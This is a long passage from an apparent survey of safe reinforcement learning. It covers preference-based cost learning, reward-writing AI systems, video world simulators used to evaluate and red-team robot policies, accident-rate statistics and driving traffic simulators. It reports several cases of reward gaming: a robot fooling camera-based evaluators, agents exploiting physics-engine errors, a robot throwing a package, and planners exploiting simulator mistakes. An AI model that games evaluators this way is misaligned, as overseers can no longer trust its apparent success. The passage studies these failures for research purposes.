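The plain Bradley–Terry version exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks, and PbCRL exceeded it on none. RLSF was safe mainly because it achieved little. Its own result of 24.7 in the Goal task looks better, but it was obtained under very different conditions. Li and colleagues gave every method 20,000 queries and a stricter limit. If each query had covered a single step, the 20,000 queries would have covered 20 episodes.

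People could provide 20,000 comparisons. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. At that pace, 20,000 would take around 22 hours, although comparing longer episodes would be slower. But the labels for PbCRL came from a program that read the true cost, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume feedback without noise or inconsistency.

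The method also didn't avoid violations. Its first 18,000 queries used recordings of an agent trained with PPO-Lagrangian, and the other 2,000 used the new agent's behavior during its own training. Both sources had to include unsafe episodes for the labels to be informative.

#### Learning from people who want different things

The feedback in these experiments came from one source with one idea of the task. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, consider users who want different things, such as different target speeds, but agree on what is dangerous. They prove that all users will prefer a safe clip of L steps to an unsafe one if the penalty for each unsafe step is more than 2L times the largest reward that any user's own goal can give or take away in one step. With 20 steps and a largest reward of 1, the penalty must exceed 40. This condition rules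 out users who would accept a little danger in exchange for enough progress.

The simplest way to use such preferences is to train one reward model on all of them and add its output to the reward for a new task. This method works badly when one group of users supplies most of the answers, because the model learns that group's goal along with the shared rule. Lin and Brown instead learn a set of skills, each suited to some users, and train a policy that chooses among them. Because every skill is supposed to be safe, the combination should be too.

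Over six simulated tasks, the two versions of this method reduced the average cost to 2% and 3% of that of an agent that ignored safety. They earned 92% and 93% as much reward as an algorithm that received the true cost. Adding the reward model at equal weight reduced the cost to 5% and earned 82% as much reward, measured against the same two baselines. A program again wrote the labels. When Lin and Brown flipped some of them at random, safety got worse but the task reward hardly changed. Some of the recordings came from agents they had trained without any safety reward, so the violations happened before the method started.

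Gong and colleagues also worked from existing recordings, using 10,000 labelled pairs of segments. Across the ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks they list, the agent's cost averaged 78% of the limit but exceeded it in three tasks.

Their work is also the exception in using feedback from people, who provided the labels in a highway simulator and then judged the results. They rated 87% of the agent's drives through an intersection and 83% of its U-turns as safe, compared with 70% and 55% for a method that learned separate reward and cost models. These percentages come from a small number of drives, and more than one in eight of the agent's drives was still unsafe.

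In all four projects, the agent did something dangerous in the engine before a person or a program labelled it as dangerous. None of them used the engine to show a person dangers the agent had not yet encountered, as ReQueST would.

### Fooling the camera and the engine

People who judge simulated behaviour see only images of it. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand between the object and the camera. It appeared to be grasping the object, so the evaluators rewarded it.

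A flat image makes this easy because it loses depth. A camera shows a point at a horizontal position proportional to X/Z, where X is how far the point is to the side and Z is its distance from the camera. A hand 10 cm to the side at a distance of 1 m therefore appears in the same place as a ball 20 cm to the side at 2 m. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that the evaluators could estimate depth. A second camera or a display of contact forces would also have worked. Physics engines already compute these forces, and the force between the hand and the object would have been zero.

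The same ambiguity affects safety labels. From one angle, a robot arm that passes 10 cm in front of a vase can appear to hit it, and an arm's contact with the back of the vase may not be visible at all.

Agents can also exploit errors in the physics engine, some of which come from the time step. The simplest update rule moves an object using its old velocity instead of its new one, which adds energy to a spring at every step. If the spring vibrates 16 times per second and each step takes 2 milliseconds, the energy grows by about 4% per step and doubles in less than 40 milliseconds. MuJoCo's default rule avoids this particular error. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes simulated creatures that evolved to twitch because numerical errors built up and moved them at unrealistic speeds.

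Contact is another source of errors. An object moving at 10 metres per second covers 2 cm in a 2-millisecond step, so it can pass through a wall 1 cm thick if the engine checks for overlap only at the end of each step. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), teams of agents competed in MuJoCo. The hiders learned to force ramps out of the play area by exploiting the contact physics, so the seekers couldn't use them. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it, because the environment let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the floor.

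Human feedback offers some protection against such tricks, since a person who sees a ramp vanish through a wall can reject the clip. An automatic violation count offers no such protection, because if an arm passes through a vase between two time steps, the engine registers no contact and the cost stays at zero.

### Programs that write the reward

Physics engines are now fast enough for researchers to automate the choice of reward. An AI model writes a reward function as code, the engine trains a policy on it, and the results guide the next version. Eureka, an early system of this kind, revised its code using only numbers such as the success rate. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows how relying on such numbers can go wrong. A humanoid robot was supposed to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. The robot trained with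 Eureka's reward threw the package to the target, and this counted as a success.

Their system, RDA, also looks at the behaviour. It splits the instruction into steps, trains policies on several candidate rewards, and has a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images as well as text) watch videos of the policies and explain which steps went wrong. On 12 tabletop tasks, RDA succeeded 90% of the time and scored 0.95 out of 1 for following the instructions. On four humanoid tasks, it succeeded about as often as Eureka but followed the instructions better.

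*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to styles of movement, such as a trot or a crab-like walk. The system keeps a tree of all the rewards it has tried, with videos and an analysis of each, so that it can return to an earlier version when a change makes things worse. Over seven tasks, a video model rated its results 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.56 for the best of five earlier methods. The advantage was more modest with human judges, who preferred ROOT's behaviour in 51% to 63% of comparisons. The team also ran a learned trot on a real four-legged robot.

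Neither system measures safety. RDA reports task success and how well the behaviour matches the instruction, as judged by another AI model from video. Sadikoglu and colleagues include survival in some of their scores, which captures falls at the end of training, but they don't count collisions or damage. A gentle push is probably safer than a throw, so following instructions better may reduce accidents. Nobody has shown how large that reduction would be, although the physics engine could record every impact.

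Judging from video also has the weakness that the grasping robot exploited. For the trot, the video model gave one of the earlier methods 4.61 out of 5, almost the same as ROOT's 4.67. But on a combined measure of survival, speed, footfalls and smoothness, calculated from the simulator's data, the earlier method scored 9.8% and ROOT scored 86.8%. The video score may have missed this difference because the robot trotted convincingly at the wrong speed.

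These systems also depend on unlimited attempts. For each tabletop task, RDA trains four candidates in each of five rounds, with 50 million steps per candidate, for a total of one billion steps.

### What an engine can stand in for

Physics engines make it easy to reset a robot after a fall and to record every fall. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) used this to count how many times a robot falls while learning to walk, which would be expensive to measure on hardware. In this method, a separate recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a region that the designer considers safe. The learner updates its policy using only its own actions, so that the controller's actions don't distort the result.

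On three simulated robots, this led to 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls during training than PPO, a standard algorithm, with equal or better final reward. The comparison assumes that a recovery controller already exists. If that controller learned by trial and error, the falls during its training should count too. The designer also has to know where the safe region is, which a safe reward learner has to find out from people. Still, Daneshmand and colleagues report the number of falls during training, which most work on learned costs leaves out.

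An engine also lets designers train policies with safeguards before deployment. Walter and colleagues explain that a policy trained without a safeguard may come to rely on unsafe actions, and can fail when a safeguard blocks them on the real robot.

The counts are exact only for the simulated scene. Engines usually assign each surface a single friction value, while friction on a real table changes with dust, moisture and wear. With the cup, raising friction from 0.5 to 0.6 was enough to turn a safe push into an accident. Designers often vary friction and mass between training episodes so that the policy has to work across a range of values. This helps if the real value lies within that range and the simulator models the relevant effect. Soft objects are harder to simulate because engines represent cloth or rubber as a mesh of connected points, which takes more computing and still requires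 somebody to measure the material's stiffness. Simulators learned from video don't need such measurements, but they introduce other errors.

Simulators often don't model breakage at all. Safety-Gymnasium describes its vases as fragile, but its rule penalizes any contact with a vase or movement of it. That rule would forbid a robot from picking up a porcelain cup. To allow such handling, the engine would need a separate model of how much force porcelain can withstand.

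## Video simulators that judge real robots

In 2022, Rahtz and colleagues couldn't check their finished agent in their learned simulator because its blurry images didn't stay coherent for a whole episode. Since then, developers have built robot simulators from large video generators trained on huge collections of ordinary video. These simulators can rank robot policies by quality almost correctly, and in one of them people saw dangerous behaviour that a real robot then repeated. The simulators can't yet show that accidents are rare. They are still weakest at simulating contact between objects, and even with sharp video, confirming a low accident rate takes many real trials.

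### From robot poses to video

Google DeepMind's robotics team ran the most relevant test, described in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The team began with Veo 2, a model that generates video from text by turning random noise in a compressed format into video, removing the noise in steps. They trained it further on recordings of robots handling objects, so that it takes the current camera image and a sequence of planned robot poses and generates the images that should follow.

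The robot has two arms and four cameras: one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist. The simulator generates all four views as one tiled picture, because an object hidden from one camera may be visible to another.

To test a policy, the program gives it a written instruction and real images from the start of an episode. The policy outputs about a second of arm movements, the simulator generates video of those movements, and the policy uses the generated images to choose its next movements. The test uses no real images after the start, so errors can build up.

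The poses specify where the grippers should go but not how hard they press. Whether a bottle slips or a lid gives way depends on forces that the simulator has to infer from pictures.

The simulated arm must also follow its commands, or the clip will show the outcome of a different movement. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of feeding actions into one video model and scored how closely the simulated arm followed the recorded path. The score was 0.16 both with no action input and when the network read the actions from a separate list. It rose to 0.35 when they drew the planned gripper positions as an image aligned with the camera picture and fed the two in together. For the moving wrist cameras, the extra image encodes the direction of each pixel's line of sight, which helps the model distinguish camera motion from object motion.

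### Predicted and real success

Choromanski and colleagues used five tabletop tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They varied the objects, backgrounds and instructions to make 80 test cases. Some instructions contained typing errors and others were in a different language. The researchers ran eight versions of one policy in the simulator and on real robots, and people marked each eight-second generated video as a success or a failure. The study included more than 1,600 real trials, counting the later tests on altered scenes.

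The simulator accurately ranked the eight policies by success rate but predicted rates that were too low, perhaps because an object that vanishes from the video turns a success into a failure.

One of their two measures of agreement penalizes only errors in how the simulator ranks policies. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other whose order with it the simulator reverses, then averages these differences over all policies. If two policies really succeed 60% and 50% of the time and the simulator reverses their order, the result is 0.10. If the simulator halves every success rate but keeps the order, the result is a perfect 0. The other measure, the Pearson correlation, does not detect such an error either. Real rates of 80%, 60% and 40% have a correlation of exactly 1 with predictions of 40%, 30% and 20%.

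Choromanski and colleagues then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, and a second version of Veo to fill in the other camera views. They rebuilt these scenes on real tables to check the predictions. For their best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that soft toys would affect its success least, the cloth more, and an unfamiliar object most, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates.

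The videos also showed why the policy failed, which a designer couldn't learn from a success rate alone. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a banana instead, and many of its failures with unfamiliar objects followed this pattern.

### A hand next to the red block

The same editing lets researchers look for dangerous behaviour, a practice called red teaming, without putting anyone at risk. Choromanski and colleagues generated pairs of a scene and a request, and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to filter them. Each pair had to contain a hazard and some ambiguity, such as which bottle to pick up, where to put something down, how to hold a knife, or how to move near a person. Judging what was safe also had to require both the picture and the request.

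The safety tests exclude obviously dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device, because a filter can reject those before the robot moves. The simulator is useful for the remaining cases, where the danger depends on how the policy carries out an ordinary request.

In one generated video, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The gripper moved to the block and touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors was still lying on it, which could break the screen. When Choromanski and colleagues set up both scenes with props, the real robot did the same things.

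This comes close to what ReQueST needed in 2022, a clip in which a person can recognise an accident that hasn't happened yet. The search is narrower, though, because it shows only what an existing policy does in each scene, while ReQueST's optimiser can generate dangerous behaviour that no policy has yet produced. The people who watched these clips also weren't training a reward model.

The study also reports examples but gives no figures for how many simulated dangers failed to appear on the real robot, or how many real dangers the simulator missed. The number of false alarms matters little for finding problems, since a person can discard each one after one careful test. But a designer who wants to treat a clean result as evidence of safety needs to know how many real dangers the simulator misses.

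The person's hand is another weakness, because the robot's planned poses control its arms in the video but nothing specifies what the person does. Real people may pull back or reach for the block themselves, and the simulator generates whichever movement is likely given its training videos.

### Objects from nowhere

One of the failed videos from Choromanski and colleagues shows an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. They say contact, especially with small objects, is still a problem, and they expect more varied recordings of contact to help.

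*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models, distinguishes coherence from consistency. A video is coherent if each frame follows smoothly from the last, and consistent if all the frames could come from one possible world. A video in which an object gradually fades in is coherent but not consistent.

For human feedback, a clear video with wrong physics may be more dangerous than a blurry one. The contractors in 2022 could see when a clip was unreadable. But if a sharp, smooth clip shows a cup surviving a knock that would have broken a real one, the person labeling it has no visible sign of the error and would label the knock harmless.

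Eight-second episodes also leave out accidents that take longer to develop. Choromanski and colleagues describe a minute or more of consistent video from several cameras as a future milestone.

### Three evaluators from 2026

Three projects from 2026 tried to make such tests longer, cheaper or more accurate. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran eight existing policies in a video simulator for 30 seconds at a time and compared the results with RoboArena, a public leaderboard based on real trials. *BWM* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested one policy on six tasks, including folding a towel and pushing a ball into a box. Ma and colleagues (2026) built a large dataset of matched real and simulated episodes to find out what makes a simulator good at evaluating policies, then trained their own simulator, GigaWorld-1.

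| | Tasks | Real trials | Who or what scored the videos | Agreement with real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | 5, plus altered scenes | More than 1,600, with 8 policies | People | Correlation of 0.86 across types of scene change, for one policy |
| Jeon and colleagues | Varied tasks from RoboArena | No new ones; existing leaderboard scores for 8 policies | GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 5 | Correlation of 0.989 across policies |
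| Tan and colleagues | 6 | 150, with 1 policy | A success criterion for each task | Correlation of 0.908 across tasks |
| Ma and colleagues | 8 in the dataset, 4 in the final check | 2,989 recordings, about half of them made by policies | People, then a vision-language model trained on their scores | Closer to real success rates than 3 competition entries |

The correlations measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the simulators. Jeon and colleagues compared policies with each other, while Tan and colleagues compared tasks for a single policy. Both studies also had few data points. By a standard calculation, a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies is compatible with a true value anywhere above about 0.94, which is still very good. A correlation of 0.908 across six tasks is compatible with anything from about 0.4 to 0.99.

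Jeon and colleagues kept their long videos stable by training the simulator partly on its own slightly imperfect images, so that it learned to recover from small errors. But this training can also teach the simulator the wrong result for an action. If the simulated gripper has drifted a centimetre to the left and would now miss the cup, while the recording still shows the cup being lifted, the simulator learns that a gripper in the wrong place can lift the cup. They therefore mixed in steps that start from recorded frames, where the action matches its result. Leaving out those steps harmed video quality more than leaving out the training on imperfect images.

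The evaluation produced 4,186 videos and took about 100 hours on one high-end GPU. It also covered scenes that would be hard to reach with a robot, such as a spacecraft and a nuclear facility, which an image editor made from ordinary RoboArena pictures. No real robots had been run in these settings, so the simulated results were compared with the ordinary leaderboard, and the correlation was 0.970. This shows that the new backgrounds hardly changed the simulated ranking, but it is unknown whether they would change the real one.

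Ma and colleagues collected simulated episodes from more than 100 teams in a public competition, and three people scored each one. A score of 3 or 2 meant the simulator predicted the right outcome, with good or flawed video respectively. A score of 1 or 0 meant it predicted the wrong outcome. They then compared these scores with automatic measures of video quality. Background stability correlated at −0.45 with the human scores, because a simulator that ignores the robot's actions and generates a still picture has a perfectly stable background. An AI model's rating of how realistic the contact looked correlated at −0.11, so it was useless for choosing a simulator.

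Ma and colleagues also trained a vision-language model to replace the human scorers. Its score matched the human score exactly on 88% of more than 5,000 videos and was within one point on 99%. One point can be the difference between a right and a wrong prediction, so the 99% figure is less reassuring than it sounds.

Ma and colleagues report that GigaWorld-1 beats a strong general video model by 14.9%, but that figure averages six measures of video quality, including how attractive the picture is. In a more relevant final check on four tasks, GigaWorld-1's predicted success rates were closer to the real ones than those of the competition entries, which often overestimated success. Ma and colleagues still list overly optimistic predictions about failures that depend on contact as a problem for future work, and say that their dataset doesn't cover safety-critical tasks.

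### Why ranking is easier than predicting accidents

Suppose one policy succeeds in 70% of trials and another in 50%. With 100 trials each, the better policy scores higher more than 99% of the time. A simulator can rank the two correctly even if its predicted success rates are wrong. For example, if it turns a third of each policy's successes into failures, it predicts about 47% and 33%.

Now suppose the first policy causes an accident in 0.5% of trials and the second in 0.1%. If we run 100 trials of each, there is a 55% chance that neither causes an accident, in which case we can't tell which is safer. A simulator can run far more trials, but its errors matter more. Suppose it shows every real accident but also generates a false one in 1% of safe episodes. If accidents really happen once in 1,000 episodes, 10,000 simulated episodes will contain about 10 real accidents and 100 false ones.

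Results from Tan and colleagues show that a simulator can be much better at one of these two abilities than the other. One test used five policies that differed greatly in skill because they had been trained on between 10% and 100% of the available data. An earlier simulator, Ctrl-World, predicted their relative performance with a correlation of 0.986 to results from a physics engine. In the test with one policy and six real tasks, Ctrl-World's correlation was only 0.19. The tests differ in other ways too, but telling a well-trained policy from a barely trained one is clearly easier than predicting how one policy will do on different tasks.

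The same test shows that a simulator trained only on successes can greatly overestimate how often a robot succeeds. The real robot pushed the ball into the box in 32% of attempts. Tan and colleagues' simulator predicted 96% when they trained it only on successful recordings, and 36% when they included failures. Across all six tasks, adding failures cut the average error from 37 percentage points to 15. Nearly all the remaining errors of more than a few points were still too large for a safety case, and the simulator overestimated the robot's success on four of the six tasks.

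The scoring can also hide accidents. Jeon and colleagues' scale runs from 0 for failure to 5 for success, and it gives a policy partial credit when the simulator breaks down. A video that goes wrong just as the robot touches the object gets a 3, while a policy that approaches the object without touching it gets a 2. This is a fair way to compare skill, because the policy isn't to blame for a bad simulator. For safety, the order should be reversed, because things get knocked over at the moment of contact and the failed video can't show whether that happened.

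GPT-4o also receives only one frame per second, so a brief collision can fall between two frames. It scores each video in two halves and keeps the higher score, skipping the second half if the first is a success. A robot that puts a cup on a shelf in the first half and knocks it off in the second would get full marks.

Jeon and colleagues set out to rank policies by how well they do their tasks, so none of this makes the 0.989 wrong. A safety evaluation would need to count unreadable contact as a possible accident and score the whole episode at a higher frame rate.

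### How a planner finds the simulator's mistakes

The policies in these evaluations hadn't trained inside the simulators used to test them, so they had no opportunity to adapt to the simulators' errors. A planner that searches for high scores in a simulator could exploit such errors.

Suppose every plan open to the robot ends in a collision, but the simulator fails to show the collision in 1% of them. Someone who checks one random plan will almost certainly see the danger. The planner that Rahtz and colleagues used, however, compares 128 plans at a time. If the simulator's errors are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one of the 128 looks safe, and the planner will choose it. Comparing more plans raises that chance.

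A policy trained in a simulator can gradually do the same thing, because whenever it gains from an error by accident, training makes the behaviour that produced the gain more likely.

Agrawal and colleagues measured this in 2025 in the maze experiment described earlier, where plans kept improving only inside the learned simulator. In 2026, Tan and colleagues measured a related problem, in which simulator errors pass into a policy through its training data. They trained a policy on 50 real recordings per task, then added 40 generated ones. Adding videos from an older simulator, WorldGym, lowered real-world success at folding a towel from 64% to 28%. Adding videos from their own simulator instead raised it to 88%, and raised average success over the six tasks from 51% to 71%. These policies imitated recordings and didn't search for high scores, so the improvement doesn't show that the better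 simulator is free of errors a planner could exploit.

One common defence is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's score:

score = R̂ − λu

Here R̂ is the plan's predicted reward, u is the disagreement among several simulators about its outcome, and λ sets how heavily the planner penalizes that disagreement. Suppose one plan has a predicted reward of 10 and a disagreement of 0.5, and another has 8 and 0.1. With λ = 10 their scores are 5 and 7, so the planner picks the second plan despite its lower predicted reward. Seo and colleagues' safeguard goes further and treats any state with too much disagreement as a failure.

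The penalty works only if the simulators' predictions differ where they are wrong. If none of the simulators was trained on video of a plate breaking, they may all predict that the plate survives. The penalty also takes a lot of compute with large video models. One version of Tan and colleagues' simulator took about 929 GPU-hours to train, so training five would take more than 4,600. Generating several videos from a single simulator takes less compute, but they can all show the same wrong outcome.

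Another defence is to run the plans that the simulator rates highly on the real robot, then retrain the simulator on what happened. WoVR, a 2026 method from Tan and colleagues, keeps updating the simulator as the policy changes, and starts simulated episodes from selected key frames so that errors have less time to build up. But retraining didn't help the gradient-based planner in Agrawal and colleagues' maze, and it requires running untested plans on the real robot. Slow movements, soft objects and props reduce the harm, but they also change the contact that the simulator is supposed to learn.

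Even when a simulator is used only to choose between finished policies, the choice favors policies that the simulator overrates. If 50 policies are equally good and the simulator's estimates of their success rates are off by about 5 percentage points at random, the one that looks best will appear about 11 points better than it is. The chosen policy therefore needs a new test on the real robot.

### How much a clean record proves

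Suppose the robot completes n real trials without an accident. If the true accident rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a robot has no accidents in n trials, the designer can claim with 95% confidence that its accident rate is below about 3/n. After 300 trials without an accident, that limit is 1%. A robot that does 100 such tasks a day at a rate just under 1% would still average almost one accident a day.

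Lower rates become impractical to confirm. Confirming a rate under 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without an accident, or 500 hours of robot time if each trial takes one minute, including the reset. A single accident in n trials raises the upper limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so after one accident in 300 trials the designer can claim only that the rate is under 1.6%.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble the robot's actual work. Three hundred runs with the same ten cups on the same table are weak evidence of how the robot will handle an eleventh cup. If the designer changes the policy, it needs a new set of trials, because the old ones tested a different policy. The Veo study ran 1,600 trials across eight policies. If they were divided equally, each policy would have 200, and 200 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is under 1.5%.

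The same formula applies inside a simulator, where running 30,000 episodes is practical. But a run with no accidents puts an upper bound only on the rate of simulated accidents. To draw any conclusion about the real robot, the designer also has to know how often the simulator is wrong.

### Correcting the simulator with real trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to measure the simulator's error and then correct a large number of simulated ones. The key step is to run each real trial in the simulator as well, with the same object in the same position. In its simplest form, the estimate of real performance is

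average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

The first average covers many trials run only in the simulator, and the second covers the paired trials. Suppose the robot succeeds in 80% of 2,000 simulated trials. In 100 paired trials, it succeeds 70% of the time in reality and 78% in the simulator. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 8 points on the pairs, and subtracting that from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 72%.

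If the paired objects are a fair sample of the objects the robot will meet, this estimate is right on average even when the simulator is badly biased, but a bad simulator makes it less precise. With many simulated trials, almost all the uncertainty comes from the paired differences, so the method helps only if these differences vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5 for the method to help.

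Badithela and colleagues tested the method with a robot arm, about 120 objects (mostly toy kitchen items) and a physics engine. They gave partial scores for partly completed tasks and used 60 pairs of real and simulated scores at a time. For a policy trained to pick up a tomato, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated trials narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, so the same precision required about a quarter fewer real trials. For a more general policy, the correlation was 0.59, and the number of real trials needed fell by over 20%. When they restricted that policy to three easy starting positions, the correlation dropped to about zero, and no number of simulated trials helped.

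Each real score behind these correlations comes from a single object and at most five trials. A high correlation is much harder to achieve with such scores than with averages over hundreds of trials, which Jeon and colleagues used for their reported 0.989. A simulator can get every policy's average right and still be wrong about which cup falls. Badithela and colleagues suggest trying the correction with video simulators, which don't need a 3D model of every object.

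Their method estimates average performance, and for rare accidents the arithmetic is less kind. Every real accident either also appears in the matching simulated trial or doesn't, so

real accident rate ≤ simulated accident rate + rate of accidents the simulator misses

With a million simulated episodes, the designer can estimate the first term on the right precisely, but the second depends entirely on the paired trials. If 300 pairs contain no missed accident, the 3/n rule limits the rate of missed accidents to 1%. The designer still can't claim a real accident rate below about 1%, which is no better than the limit from 300 accident-free real trials and no simulator.

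To do better, the designer has to know something about where the simulator fails. Badithela and colleagues propose choosing real trials where the gap between simulation and reality is likely to be largest. If most missed accidents involve glass, for example, it makes sense to test mostly glass in the real trials and weight the results by how often the robot will handle glass in use. This can lower the limit if the remaining trials also show that the simulator rarely misses accidents with other materials. However, it also means testing the real robot where it is most likely to break something.

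## Driving simulators in which other road users react

In the Veo tests, nothing specified what the person with a hand near the red block would do. Developers of self-driving cars have to decide how every simulated road user behaves, because a car can't merge or cross a junction safely without allowing for the others. Their simulators can now simulate more than a hundred road users at once, and the cars accelerate, steer and brake roughly as real ones do. Simulating contact is less of a problem than it is for a robot arm, because good driving avoids collisions.

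### Replay, rules and learned drivers

The simplest way to fill a simulated road is to replay a recording. Developers put their agent in place of the car that made the recording and move everyone else along the recorded paths. This looks realistic until the agent does something the original driver didn't do. After that, the other road users still move in response to the original driver's actions, not the agent's. According to *MixSim* (2023), the self-driving industry still relied largely on this kind of replay.

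Another option is to give each car a fixed rule. A common one, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), computes a car's acceleration from the gap to the car ahead:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants, s the gap and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. The gap the driver wants, s*, depends on a minimum distance s₀, a time gap T, and comfortable rates of acceleration a and braking b.

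The third option is a neural network that chooses each road user's next movement based on what everyone has just done. It can learn this from recordings of people or by practising in the simulator.

In the terms used earlier, replayed cars are scripted agents, while IDM cars and trained networks are reactive agents. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replay makes other drivers look far too aggressive, because they never give way, and that rules like IDM make them too accommodating.

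### One merge, three kinds of driver

Suppose a driver in a recording waits on a motorway ramp until a car in the main lane has passed. The simulated agent instead pulls out at 20 metres per second, 15 metres ahead of that car, which is travelling at 25 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 5 metres every second, so a replayed car, which never brakes, hits the agent after 3 seconds.

A person would probably have braked. With a reaction time of one second, the gap is down to 10 metres when the braking starts. Slowing by 2.5 m/s² then uses up another 5²/(2 × 2.5) = 5 metres before the speeds match, which leaves 5 metres. With that braking, the merge would be unpleasant but would not end in the crash that the simulator produced.

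IDM has the opposite flaw, in that its cars give way too readily. With typical settings (s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s², and a desired speed of 25 m/s), the desired gap is about 84 metres and the formula gives a braking rate of 31 m/s², roughly three times what tyres can deliver. Programs usually cap this rate, but the car still brakes instantly and as hard as the cap allows. A car controlled by a learned model can give way just as readily if nearly every driver in its training data did.

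The table compares what happens when the agent pulls out 15 metres ahead and when it cuts in at 6 metres.

| Driver behind | 15 metres ahead | 6 metres ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed car, never brakes | Crash after 3 seconds | Crash after 1.2 seconds |
| Over-polite car, brakes at once at 5 m/s² | 12.5 metres left | 3.5 metres left |
| Person with a one-second reaction time | 5 metres left | Crash, even when braking at 8 m/s² |

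Suppose a person labels clips of these merges to train a reward model. The clip with the replayed car ends in a crash, so they label it unsafe. The label is correct for that clip, but the reward model learns that pulling out 15 metres ahead of another car is dangerous. In heavy traffic, the agent may then wait indefinitely at the end of the ramp for a larger gap.

If a simulated car yields too readily, the agent can cut in 6 metres ahead of it without hurting anyone, and it makes better progress than in a clip where it waits. A person who prefers the clip where it cuts in trains the reward model to score cutting in highly. The agent could then cause a crash by cutting in front of a human driver who doesn't yield as readily.

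Replay can also make a test too easy. If the recorded driver slowed down to let someone in, the replayed car slows down whatever the agent does, leaving the agent a gap.

The damage from these errors depends on what the person labels. Two overlapping cars are a bad state in any simulator. If the reward model scores only states like that, its labels are right even when the traffic model is wrong, and a better traffic model fixes the error without new feedback. If the person labels whole clips, the reward model learns the error and keeps it even after the traffic model is fixed. Penalising the approach to danger, as the contractors did in the 3D arena, would also help here, because a 6-metre gap at motorway speed is unsafe whether or not the car behind stops in time. But the person then has to judge speeds and distances from a video.

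### Scoring realism

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) is a public competition to simulate realistic traffic. Entrants receive a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic, and produce 32 simulations of the next 8 seconds, each with up to 128 road users. They must use separate models for the self-driving car and the other road users, and both models update ten times a second.

Each scene has only one recorded ending, so the score measures how probable the simulations make that ending. For speed, the program pools a road user's simulated speeds into a histogram. It then looks up p_t, the share of them that fall into the same bin as the recorded speed at time t, and combines these shares over all T moments:

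m = exp((log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T)

Two moments with shares of 0.5 and 0.125 give a score of 0.25, below their plain average of 0.31, so moments to which the simulator gave a very low probability reduce the score more than they would in a plain average. WOSAC calculates this score for nine quantities, including acceleration, distance to the nearest object and time to collision. The final score is a weighted average of these nine scores, in which collisions and leaving the road count double.

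On this scale, cars that kept their last speed and direction scored 0.287, and the 2023 winner scored 0.645. Copying what the cars actually did scored only 0.722, because a car's speed varies over 8 seconds, which spreads out the pooled histogram.

Scores from different years are hard to compare because the organisers changed the scale. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), the winning team's report, gives a score of 0.517 on the earlier scale. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 on the 2024 test for SUMO, a traditional rule-based simulator.

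*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares three ways of training simulated drivers. Drivers trained only by practising with each other scored 0.68 for realism, and adding a little human data raised this to 0.725. A network that learned from 52 days of human driving scored 0.755, but it crashed more often and completed fewer drives than the drivers trained with both practice and human data. A designer therefore needs to measure realism and safety separately.

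The score also provides little information about the merge. Entrants control the self-driving car as well as the traffic, and they score best if that car drives much like the recorded one. The other road users then seldom have to respond to surprising moves like those an agent in training will make. Montali and colleagues suggest testing the traffic against cars that the entrants don't control.

They also point out that several entrants searched for endings without collisions. People prefer such endings, but real roads have distracted drivers. If designers asked people to choose the better of two traffic clips, the same preference might give them simulated drivers who are too polite.

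### Learning to drive among copies

In self-play, many copies of one policy train together, so the other cars during training are also learning agents. Self-play is attractive, according to *TerraZero* (2026), because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy, and the situations get harder without anyone having to design them.

The largest published example is Apple's GIGAFLOW, described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). It ran 38,400 simulated worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs, and used no recordings of people.

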